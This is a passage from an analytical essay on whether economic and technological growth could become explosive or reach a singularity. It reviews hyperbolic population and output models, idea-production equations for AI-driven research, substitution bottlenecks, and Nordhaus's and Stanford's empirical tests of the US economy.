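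Von Foerster and his co-authors had wanted something like this to happen. They wrote that holding the population steady would require halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family, and they proposed a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat". The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily. China and some other countries imposed limits on births, but in most of the world the rate fell because individual families chose to have fewer children.

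Population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are now having children, as the demographer Frank Swiaczny explains in WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The slowdown follows the S-curve that Modis fitted to 20th-century data, even though food and space had not run out. A feedback loop can therefore stop long before it reaches a physical limit if part of it depends on what people want.

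### Roodman's model of world output

Population covers only one part of Kremer's loop. David Roodman instead modelled gross world product, the total output of the world's economies, which also includes the gains in income per person since the Industrial Revolution. If Y is world output, the basic idea of his model is

growth rate of Y = sYᴮ + δ + random shock,

where s, B and δ are constants. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, and δ allows for steady losses such as worn-out equipment. If B were zero, average growth would be exponential, while any value above zero pushes it towards a hyperbola.

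The random shocks represent events such as epidemics, wars and lucky discoveries. Roodman gives the example of a disaster that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Each shock affects later growth because a larger economy grows faster. Earlier researchers had usually ignored this effect by fitting a fixed curve and treating any gap between the curve and the data as an error. Roodman's method calculates a range of possible histories from each starting point, so he can check how often the actual economy falls outside the range.

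In his preferred version, the data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If we ignore δ, each doubling of world output raises its growth rate by about 46%. Starting from the 2019 level, the median year in which the model's output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The model gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that this never happens.

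Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, which looks like a very good fit. Other choices of data give quite different dates, however:

| Data | Median date of infinite output or population |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE, preferred version | 2047 |
| The same, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
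| World output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Two versions differ only in the final year of their data. The one ending in 2000 puts infinity in 2031, 31 years ahead, and the one ending in 2019 puts it in 2047, still 28 years ahead. Adding 19 years of data therefore made the date 16 years later. Because the date recedes almost as fast as time passes, it is weak support for Kurzweil's 2045, although 2047 is close to it.

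The date moved later because growth since the mid-20th century has been slower than the model predicts. Output was higher than expected in 1820, 1870 and 1913, during the Industrial Revolution and its spread. From 1960 onwards, each figure falls lower in the predicted range than the one before. The model assumes that shocks are independent of one another, so a run this long in one direction should be very unlikely. Roodman acknowledges that this pattern violates the assumption.

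His equation does not include the demographic transition, so it can explain six decades of disappointing growth only as a run of bad luck, after which the old acceleration resumes. Without shocks or δ, a curve with B at 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the world economy was growing by about 3%. The tiny probability of avoiding infinity therefore means little, because it depends on the loop still working as it did before birth rates fell.

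Roodman does not expect infinite output. His model leaves out natural resources, and he ran a separate simulation in which economic activity uses them up. Output at first accelerated as before, but fell to zero once resources ran out. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than its steady recent growth suggests, and could either speed up greatly or collapse.

### How good are the ancient data?

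Nobody measured world output before modern times. Roodman assumes that people in 10,000 BCE had an average income of $400 a year, close to subsistence. Maddison's estimates begin in the year 1, and the next is for 1000. Roodman fills the gaps between estimates by assuming that average income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe because survivors had more land each.

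For most of history, the output figures are mainly population figures, which are also uncertain. A database that Roodman uses puts the possible error at 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates differ by less than this, partly because their compilers copied or adjusted one another's numbers.

Roodman tested the effect of such errors by shifting all the figures in the same direction, with the largest changes to the oldest ones. Lowering them moved the date only to 2050, and raising them moved it only to 2043. It would therefore not matter much if the ancient figures were all too high or all too low, but the test did not cover a mix of the two, which could create or hide an acceleration during the farming era.

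In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that most estimates for the period before about 1500 are too close to guesswork to show whether growth was rising gradually. Without them, much of the evidence for a smooth hyperbola disappears. The remaining data show a large increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which could have been a single change rather than the latest part of a continuous trend.

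Even if we accept the usual population figures, one hyperbola does not fit them all. For 5000 BCE, von Foerster's formula gives about 28 million people, while a widely used atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, the source of many of Roodman's figures, gives about 5 million. The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, examined estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population grew exponentially at first, doubling about every 2,100 years. Growth then sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700. His hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date, but it describes only about three centuries of human history.

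Growth has also slowed before. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, world population tripled from 50 million to 150 million between 1000 and 200 BCE, but reached only 265 million by 1000 CE. Birchenall calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the population would have reached today's level by 1000 CE. These numbers are uncertain too, but if they are roughly right, growth stopped accelerating for more than a thousand years before it began to accelerate again.

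### Growth in phases

Robin Hanson (2000) instead modelled world output over two million years as a series of exponential phases, based on hunting, farming and industry. In the simplest version, total output is a sum of exponentials that grow at different rates. A fast-growing one may begin so small that it has no visible effect for a long time, then overtake the others fairly suddenly.

Hanson estimated that output grew a few hundredfold during each phase, and that growth in each phase was about a hundred times faster than in the one before. He suggested that if another phase follows the same pattern, it might begin within the next century and double world output in days rather than years. He described the evidence as weak. It depends on only two earlier transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

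Hanson's account fits recent history better than Roodman's. Roodman's model predicts that growth speeds up as the economy expands, so a century of steady growth in the richest countries counts against it. Hanson's predicts steady growth until a new phase takes over. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820. If the industrial phase ended after 300-fold growth, and output grew 3% a year, the phase would end about 35 years after 2019, though a forecast based on two examples deserves little confidence.

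Hanson's model is also harder to test. Steady growth is evidence against Roodman's acceleration, but Hanson's model predicts it whether or not another phase is coming.

### A finite episode or an interrupted loop?

The simplest interpretation of the break is that the acceleration was temporary. It required population to grow whenever output did, which no longer happens in most of the world. Incomes can keep rising at a steady rate, but a slower-growing population will supply fewer new researchers, so growth may decline further. Davidson considers such stagnation highly plausible. If this interpretation is right, Modis is correct that there will be no economic singularity this century, even though many of his fitted ceilings were too low.

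Davidson suggests instead that AI could restore the missing link. If AI workers could do almost all the work that people do, including research, companies could use higher output to build more of them. They would produce more ideas, which would raise output again. He considers it plausible, but far from certain, that this would lead by 2100 to explosive growth, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year.

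AI workers differ from children in ways that matter for the loop. A person takes about twenty years to grow up, and richer parents tend to have fewer children. A company can copy software as soon as it has the chips to run it, and has reason to buy more chips as long as each added AI worker earns more than it costs. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) similarly argues that industrial economies turned money into machines that could not do research, whereas AI might turn money directly into researchers.

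On both readings, more people once led to faster growth, and falling birth rates ended this. The readings differ on whether machines will replace people in nearly all kinds of work, including research, which has never happened before. Machines have taken over many tasks since the Industrial Revolution, but people still had to do the rest, so the number of people continued to limit growth.

More than a century of growth near 2% in the richest countries does not rule out faster growth, since growth rates rose greatly before then and may have paused for much longer after 200 BCE. The earlier acceleration also gives no reason to expect a singularity around 2045 unless AI takes over the role population growth once played. Davidson relies mainly on the steady trend for the near future and gives the longer record more weight for distant dates. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about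 AI, but evidence about what AI can do should count for more than either.

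## What growth theory requires for an explosion

Davidson's suggestion that AI could restart the old acceleration depends on how much faster technology improves once it has already improved. The simplest models put this in one equation. Let A be the level of technology and k a positive constant. Then

dA/dt = kAᵐ,

and the exponent m decides whether growth slows down, stays steady or runs away to infinity.

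### The exponent condition

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(m − 1). If m is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. Each improvement raises the growth rate if m is above 1 and lowers it if m is below 1.

For any m other than 1, solving the equation gives

A^(1 − m) = A₀^(1 − m) + (1 − m)kt,

where A₀ is the starting level. With m above 1, the left-hand side is 1 divided by a positive power of A, and the right-hand side falls steadily with time. When it reaches zero, A is infinite. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, this happens after

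T = 1/[(m − 1)g₀]

years. With m below 1, A still grows without limit, but its growth rate after t years is g₀/[1 + (1 − m)g₀t], which sinks towards zero. The table shows what happens if technology starts at a level of 1 and grows at first by 2% a year.

| Exponent m | Growth rate after 40 years | Level after 40 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 1.96 | never |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.23 | never |
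| 1.1 | 2.2% | 2.30 | 500 years |
| 1.5 | 3.3% | 2.78 | 100 years |
| 2 | 10% | 5.00 | 50 years |

If growth starts at 2% a year in 2026, an exponent just above 1 would therefore not bring a singularity this century. For a quantity growing at that rate to reach infinity by 2100, m would have to be about 1.7, and to reach it by 2045, about 3.6. A much smaller exponent is enough if growth is already fast. If the efficiency of AI software were doubling every year, an exponent of 1.1 would take it to infinity in about 14 years.

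Growth can also be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at any date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of dA/dt = kA log A, where the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. This produces the double exponential growth that Kurzweil expects. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones count his forecast for 2045 among explosions in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date.

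### How AI researchers change the exponent

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the production of ideas, and several recent models of AI progress start from it. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ reflects how productive each one is. The constant λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The constant β is above zero if people make the easiest discoveries first, so that later ones take more effort.

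With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. Steady growth requires ever more researchers. If their number grows by n a year, technology eventually grows by λn/β a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets λ at 1 and β at 3, based on earlier measurements of research productivity. With these values, the number of researchers has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%.

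Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power C multiplied by A, where A now measures how efficiently the software uses that power. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

The exponent has risen by λ because each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Each doubling also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1.

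With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.3. With Jones and Tonetti's values it is −1, so growth would slow even with AI doing all the research. But their β describes the whole economy. The β for AI software could be very different, and researchers have to estimate it from the laboratories' own progress.

Ord credits this version of the model to Davidson and colleagues. He notes that it describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, since every copy is as able as the last. AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

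### Can harder ideas prevent an explosion?

Aghion and colleagues discuss two reasons why ideas become harder to find. The first is that new researchers have to learn more than earlier generations did before they can contribute new ideas. An AI system that can absorb far more of the existing knowledge than any person might avoid this problem. The second is that the easy discoveries may already be gone, in which case even a better researcher will find only difficult ones left.

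Harder ideas can stop an explosion that relies on software alone. They matter less if machines can do all the work in the economy, including the work of building more machines. Let K be the number of machines, let output be AK, and let v be the share of output invested in new machines. Ignoring wear and tear, K grows at the rate vA. If these machines also do the research, the growth rate of A is δK^λ A^(−β), and this rate itself changes at the rate

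λvA − β × (growth rate of A).

On a path where the growth rate of A is proportional to A, this has a simple solution:

dA/dt = [λv/(1 + β)]A².

The exponent is 2 whatever the value of β. If λ is 1 and the number of machines initially grows by 5% a year, output becomes infinite after 40 years when β is 1 and after 80 years when β is 3. A higher β delays the explosion because each improvement takes more research, but the growing number of machines eventually supplies it. The result depends on machines replacing people completely, and on land, energy and materials never running short.

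### Tasks that resist automation

Past automation may have failed to speed up growth because the tasks still done by people held back the whole economy. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Farming is the classic example. Food became cheap, but people wanted only so much of it, so they spent more of their income on services that had not become cheaper.

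How strongly slow tasks hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Aghion and colleagues and Jones and Tonetti both combine tasks in a formula of this kind:

Y^((σ − 1)/σ) = α₁Y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ − 1)/σ) + …

Here Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the outputs of individual tasks, and α₁ and α₂ are their weights. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its output goes to infinity. That task no longer limits total output, but the other tasks still keep it finite.

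Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive in tasks that make up a share s of all costs, while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

With s at 90% and σ at 0.5, the outer exponent is 1, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.1, or tenfold. The arithmetic is the same as for a ten-hour job in which a machine does nine hours of the work instantly. One hour remains, so a worker can finish ten jobs in the time one used to take. If the machine were only 100 times as fast as the person, the job would take 1.09 hours and output would rise about ninefold, so almost all of the possible gain comes long before productivity is infinite.

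The table gives the largest possible gain for different elasticities. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and Jones and Tonetti assign about a third of output to tasks that people do with their minds.

| Elasticity of substitution | Software (2%) | All cognitive work (33%) | 90% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 10 times |
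| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times | 1 billion times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

When the elasticity σ is 1, the formula for output becomes a product of powers. If tasks that account for 90% of costs become x times as productive, output rises by a factor of x^0.9, which has no upper limit. A thousandfold improvement would raise output about 500-fold. Output has a limit when σ is below 1, but that limit becomes too high to matter while σ is still well below 1, so a sceptic has to show that σ is far below 1.

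Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. They base this on many studies of how easily machines can replace workers, most of which give values below 1. They also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. A low elasticity would produce this pattern, because the price of computing would fall faster than its use rose.

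The tenfold limit also depends on the assumption that the people and equipment freed from the automated tasks do nothing useful elsewhere. If all of them could do the remaining tasks equally well, those tasks would have ten times as many resources, and output would rise 100-fold. Many would need retraining or would be unsuited to the work, so the real gain should be between tenfold and 100-fold, which is still finite.

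### Slow growth now, explosion later

The bottleneck lasts only as long as some tasks need people. Within each task, Jones and Tonetti treat machines and workers as perfect substitutes, so firms switch to machines as soon as they are cheaper. As a human task becomes scarcer, its price rises, and so does a firm's gain from automating it. The elasticity determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back output, but not how long they remain.

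Even continuous automation need not speed up growth. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Output grows steadily, and workers still receive about two-thirds of income when almost everything is automated, because the few tasks left to them are expensive and essential. A century of steady growth is therefore compatible with extensive automation, and we cannot infer from it whether the last tasks are close to being automated.

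Full automation is not always necessary for an explosion. If the elasticity is 1, machines do a share a of the tasks in making goods and a share b of the tasks in research, and better technology raises output in proportion, growth explodes if

b > β(1 − a).

It is enough for machines to do slightly more than half the tasks in both if β is 1, but they would have to do more than three-quarters if β is 3. The published proof of this result contained an error, and the economist Philip Trammell later supplied a correct proof. Aghion and colleagues find that when the elasticity is below 1, a labour-free explosion requires machines to do every essential task.

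Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come late, because growth can speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back. For example, computers can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but people still have to decide which one to invert.

Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate when an explosion would happen. In their model, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which makes both goods and further ideas cheaper to produce. They ran the model with machines improving at their past rate across US business, and again with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

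| | Machines improve as in US business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above a steady-growth path | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slower version, growth speeds up very slightly over the next 75 years, and by almost the same amount whether machines will eventually do everything or 3% of tasks will always need people. Much later, the economy explodes in the first case. In the second, growth falls back to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people become better at their work. Economic growth over the next few decades could therefore be very weak evidence of which future lies ahead.

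Jones and Tonetti's faster version reaches an explosion within this century despite assuming an elasticity of 0.3 and a β of 3. But its starting growth rate is more than twice the US rate since 2012, so it does not describe the current economy. The figures are also preliminary. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each year. When they halved its estimates, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in US business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

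### Compute, experiments and investment

The model in which AI does all the research assumes that more thinking produces more ideas. But researchers also have to test ideas, and tests need chips, laboratories and time. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is below 1 and the number of experiments stays fixed, the experiments limit what research can produce, however much thinking AI adds. The exponent then returns to 1 − β, just as with a fixed number of human researchers, and growth slows.

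With an elasticity of 1, extra thinking still helps, but less. If thinking has a weight of one-half and λ is 1, the exponent is 1.5 − β. An explosion then requires β below 0.5, instead of below 1 if experiments weren't needed. Better software could also loosen this limit by getting more information from each experiment.

Aghion and colleagues make a similar point about the physical world. Computers are about 100 billion times as fast as they were at the end of the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become. If physical work is essential, a machine with unlimited intelligence could not make output unlimited unless it invented much better ways of doing that work, which natural laws might prevent.

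Companies might not keep paying for research if each new product made the last one obsolete almost immediately, because investors would earn little from any of them. In one growth model, this reduces spending on the research steps that still need humans, and growth can even stop. This objection no longer holds if AI does those steps as well.

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked instead where the money for very fast growth would come from. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save today, so they must receive a high return to invest. In his model, the required return is

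r = p + g,

where p is about 3% a year, the rate at which people discount the future, and g is the growth in consumption per person. At 30% growth, investors would demand a return of 33%.

Let u be the share of capital devoted to making more capital, divided by the share of an investment's benefits that goes to the investor. If population grows by n a year, Hanson's equations give

g = (up − n)/(1 − u).

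Hanson estimated that u was 68% in 1995, when population was growing by 1.4% a year, which gives growth of 2%. At 80% the formula gives 5%, at 90% it gives 13% and at 95% it gives 29%. Growth stays slow for a long time and then speeds up sharply as u approaches 100%. Hanson estimated that u had been 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825 and 50% in 1905, and he extended this trend to predict fast growth around 2150. The date is very rough because his figure for 1750 comes from only two countries, but it falls after the century covered by Modis's forecast.

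A new technology could make fast growth come sooner only if it greatly raised the return on the worst investment anyone still makes. Improving a few industries would not do this, because firms would race to enter them, starting projects as soon as they were barely profitable, until the extra profit was gone. Hanson therefore thought the technology would have to improve almost every form of capital at once, and he knew of none that had. Computers had not, partly because firms still needed people who understood both computers and the business, and training them was slow. AI that could replace workers in general would come much closer to meeting his condition, because it could do those people's jobs too.

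### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI that can broadly replace human workers could make growth about ten times faster, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. They give three main reasons to think it could.

**Increasing returns.** With a given technology, twice as many workers and machines should produce about twice as much. If the larger workforce also improves the technology, output more than doubles. If companies spend the extra output on more AI, they restore the feedback loop that falling birth rates ended.

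**Fast expansion.** Companies can add AI workers as quickly as they can obtain the chips and power to run them.

**A short period of automation.** Even a limited gain produces very fast growth if it comes quickly. The tenfold increase in the earlier example is a strict upper limit, of the kind sceptics use to argue against a singularity. It would add less than 5% a year to growth if spread over fifty years, but about 26% a year if spread over ten, close to the 30% that Davidson counts as explosive. Bottlenecks can rule out infinite output and still allow an economic explosion that lasts a decade.

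Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce inputs, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and the pace of automation, and find none of them decisive. But they also think nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth will happen. They are unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how quickly the supply of land, energy and capital could grow, how much superhuman abilities would be worth, and how fast automation would proceed. Their conclusion also depends on AI being able to do most human work, a premise that excludes the weak links that Jones and Tonetti emphasize.

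A feedback loop in software alone would avoid some of these obstacles, because a better program can run on the chips that companies already have. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) considered AI systems that shorten their own training time. In Ord's description, each system makes small changes that let the next one train and run slightly faster, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. Eth and Davidson do not claim that this could go on forever, but if it did and the gains stayed large enough, the amount of AI labour would become infinite in a finite time.

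The exponent strongly affects how soon such a loop could take off. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that human engineers improve AI exponentially until it matches them, and that AI then takes over the engineering, which raises the exponent from 1 to 2. In his example, computers start at one-hundredth of the human level and double in performance every eighteen months. They match people after ten years and become infinitely intelligent about two years later. A starting gap ten times larger would delay this by less than five years.

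The short delay comes from setting the exponent to 2, which assumes that ideas do not become harder to find and that research needs only intelligence. Kendiukhov presents the numbers as an illustration and shows that other assumptions change the result completely. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of AI's intelligence, the model never reaches infinity.

### A surge that stays finite

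Most of these equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in cycles. Developers design a system, train it, and use it to help design the next one. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time. If each cycle brings a finite improvement, AI can become infinitely capable by a given date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before it. Generation times therefore have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. If every cycle lasts at least a minute, AI can't become infinitely capable in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

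An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) shows how the cycles could shrink. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on them takes over designing the next ones. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. The table compares this with a version in which no cycle can take less than a month.

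| Months from the start | Speed with no minimum cycle | Speed with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 48 | infinite | 64 |
| 60 | none | 262,144 |

For the first 46.5 months the two versions are identical. The formula that leads to infinity then fails, but the finite version still produces a 260,000-fold increase in five years. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, the increase would have been less than sixfold. Real chip factories could not retool in a month, and growth would run into physical limits, but the example shows how a model can be useful even though its last prediction is impossible. Ord makes this argument for hyperbolic growth in general. A hyperbola that fits for only a short time may still fit over a very large range of capabilities, because so much of the growth happens in that time. He counts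 it as a successful model if it fits better than an exponential and explains why growth is speeding up.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Some cycles of improvement, such as rewriting the program that surrounds an AI model and manages its work, take only seconds, but repeating them without changing the model would soon stop helping. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

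He finds a sequence of stages plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace that human researchers set. Growth speeds up as AI takes over their work and the cycles become shorter. Once the cycles cannot shrink any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally AI approaches a ceiling, perhaps a very high one, and the whole process is an S-curve, as Modis expects.

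The ceiling might also be low. Ord lists chips, learning methods and training data as possible limits, and notes that weaknesses in the AI that started an explosion could stall it. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. In fields without such answers, machines might remain below the human level even with unlimited computing power.

An infinity can result from the choice of measure alone, in which case it doesn't imply infinite intelligence. For example, as a machine's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its errors becomes infinite, but its reliability rises only to 100%.

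The theory therefore leaves the outcome to a few quantities:

| Quantity | Favours an explosion | Favours slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, λ/β | Above 1 | Below 1, unless machines also multiply |
| Elasticity of substitution | Close to 1 or above | Far below 1 |
| Tasks that only people can do | None, or few and soon automated | Some essential ones that remain |
| Compute, experiments and investment | Grow along with AI | Grow slowly |
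| Generation time | Keeps shrinking | Soon reaches a minimum |
| Ceiling | Far above the present level | Close to the present level |

An unfavourable value for one parameter can be enough to prevent infinite growth, but a large finite surge is possible under much weaker conditions. If AI made research on AI ten times faster between 2035 and 2045, that decade would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a century. Machines could far surpass people without infinite growth on any measure, and that would fulfil the central part of Kurzweil's forecast. His predictions of unlimited lifespans and molecular manufacturing are harder to fulfil this way because they require medical trials, new equipment and physical construction, where bottlenecks are likely to last longest.

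## What economic data say about an approaching singularity

Some of the quantities that determine whether growth can explode appear in ordinary economic statistics. The Yale economist William Nordhaus used them to look for early signs of an explosion in the US economy. He concluded in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) that the singularity is not near. He kept that conclusion in the journal article of the same name (Nordhaus 2021), although he calls it tentative in the introduction.

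Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as output growth above 20% a year. His tests therefore do not directly measure whether machines are becoming more intelligent than people.

### Why faster computers need not speed up the economy

Nordhaus begins with the same trend as Kurzweil, the falling cost of computing. He estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. But he objects that people also need physical goods such as food, and that almost every product takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. Cheaper computing therefore speeds up growth across the economy only if information can replace these other inputs.

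His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Let K be the amount of capital and A its effectiveness, which improves at a constant rate h. Labour grows at the rate n, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Then

growth of output = α(h + growth of K) + (1 − α)n.

The elasticity of substitution σ between the two inputs decides what happens to α.

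- If σ is below 1, α sinks towards zero, and output eventually grows no faster than labour.
- If σ is exactly 1, α stays constant, and growth settles at n + αh/(1 − α).
- If σ is above 1, α rises towards 100%, and growth keeps speeding up.

If σ is above 1, output Y eventually becomes proportional to AK. If people save a constant share s of output, capital grows at the rate sY/K. Because Y/K rises with A, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which is the double exponential growth Kurzweil expects.

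Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ at 1.25, h at 10% a year and a constant number of workers. Growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. In year 80, wages grow by 200% a year, even though workers receive a tiny share of total income.

Consumers could also speed up growth by spending more on the goods that improve fastest. This would raise average growth at most to the rate of the fastest industry, so it could not produce a singularity. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for up to 89 categories of US consumption since 1929. Categories that became cheaper usually lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods as a group gained share while their prices fell, but the pattern was not consistent across individual products.

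### Six tests, two weak passes

In 2015 Nordhaus tested for faster wage growth and for an accelerating fall in the price of capital goods, and found neither. His 2017 revision replaced these two tests with tests of the elasticity of substitution and of errors in the official statistics. The resulting six tests match the list that Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* takes from the 2021 article. The table gives his 2017 scores.

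| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding for the US | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Estimates fall on both sides of 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peak in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
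| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | From about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | Weakly positive |
| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industry | No general acceleration | Negative |

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined.

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to see when they would reach the 80% level from his simulation. Capital's share of income would get there in 2100, give or take 20 years, though his summary table puts the date 100 years away, or about 2117. Information capital's share would take more than a century. On his figures it grew by about 1.5% a year, which would bring it to 80% around 2150.

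He concludes from these dates that the singularity is not near. He calls such projections "primitive", and the range for capital's share begins in 2080. His results therefore count strongly against an economic singularity in 2045, but they do not exclude one later in the century.

The elasticity is the most important quantity in his model and the hardest to measure. The published estimates he reviews include 0.7 for US manufacturing and 1.25 from a study of recent decades. His own estimate for US business since 1948 is 1.08 if he assumes that new technology favours neither labour nor capital, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. He writes that the data offer little evidence, if any, on this question.

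The last test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of the value of digital products. Businesses buy about 77% of information technology. If these products were improving much faster than the statistics show, industries that use them, such as airlines, would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no such general pattern between 1987 and 2014.

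However, he underestimates how much improvement the statistics could miss in consumers' purchases, which make up about 2.5% of GDP. He supposes that the statistics understate this improvement by 10 percentage points a year, and calculates an error of 0.025 points in overall productivity growth. The correct product is 0.25 points, a quarter of the growth he reports for 2000–2014. An error of that size would matter, but it would be too small to conceal explosive growth.

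The test based on the ratio of capital to output is also doubtful. In the final phase of Nordhaus's model, each unit of capital produces ever more output, so the ratio falls unless statisticians fully adjust capital for its rising quality. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped this test because it could point in either direction. Without it, Nordhaus has three useful negative or ambiguous results instead of four.

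In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson accepted that the data reject this model but called it far from the only possible one. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Nordhaus used fairly short-term data and strong assumptions about how technology would change. Slow productivity growth still counts in that discussion as evidence against an early singularity, because an economic singularity would consist of faster productivity growth.

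### The indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates a wider set of tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators in some form and adds others, including interest rates and energy use. On 1 July 2026, its researchers saw no decisive evidence of an economic transformation.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
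| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; total factor productivity; labour productivity; total energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The ratings compare each indicator's average over the past year with simulations of its normal variation. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is higher than 80% of the simulated values, and as strong evidence if it is higher than 95%. The simulations use data up to 2019 but hold the trend flat after 2010, so an indicator can be rated strong just by rising at its old pace, as both of the strong ones have. They are evidence that the economy is still moving in the direction Nordhaus described, but not that it is moving faster.

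If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.6 strong ratings and 1.8 mild ones among the twelve indicators. The actual counts, two and four, are higher, but several of the indicators measure nearly the same thing, so they are not twelve separate pieces of evidence.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil sees technical improvement as the main source of growth in labour productivity, which in turn largely determines incomes. Productivity is therefore a fair test of his forecast. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that output per hour in nonfarm business rose by about 2% a year from the end of 2019 to 2025, faster than the 1.5% of 2007–2019 but only about the average since 1947.

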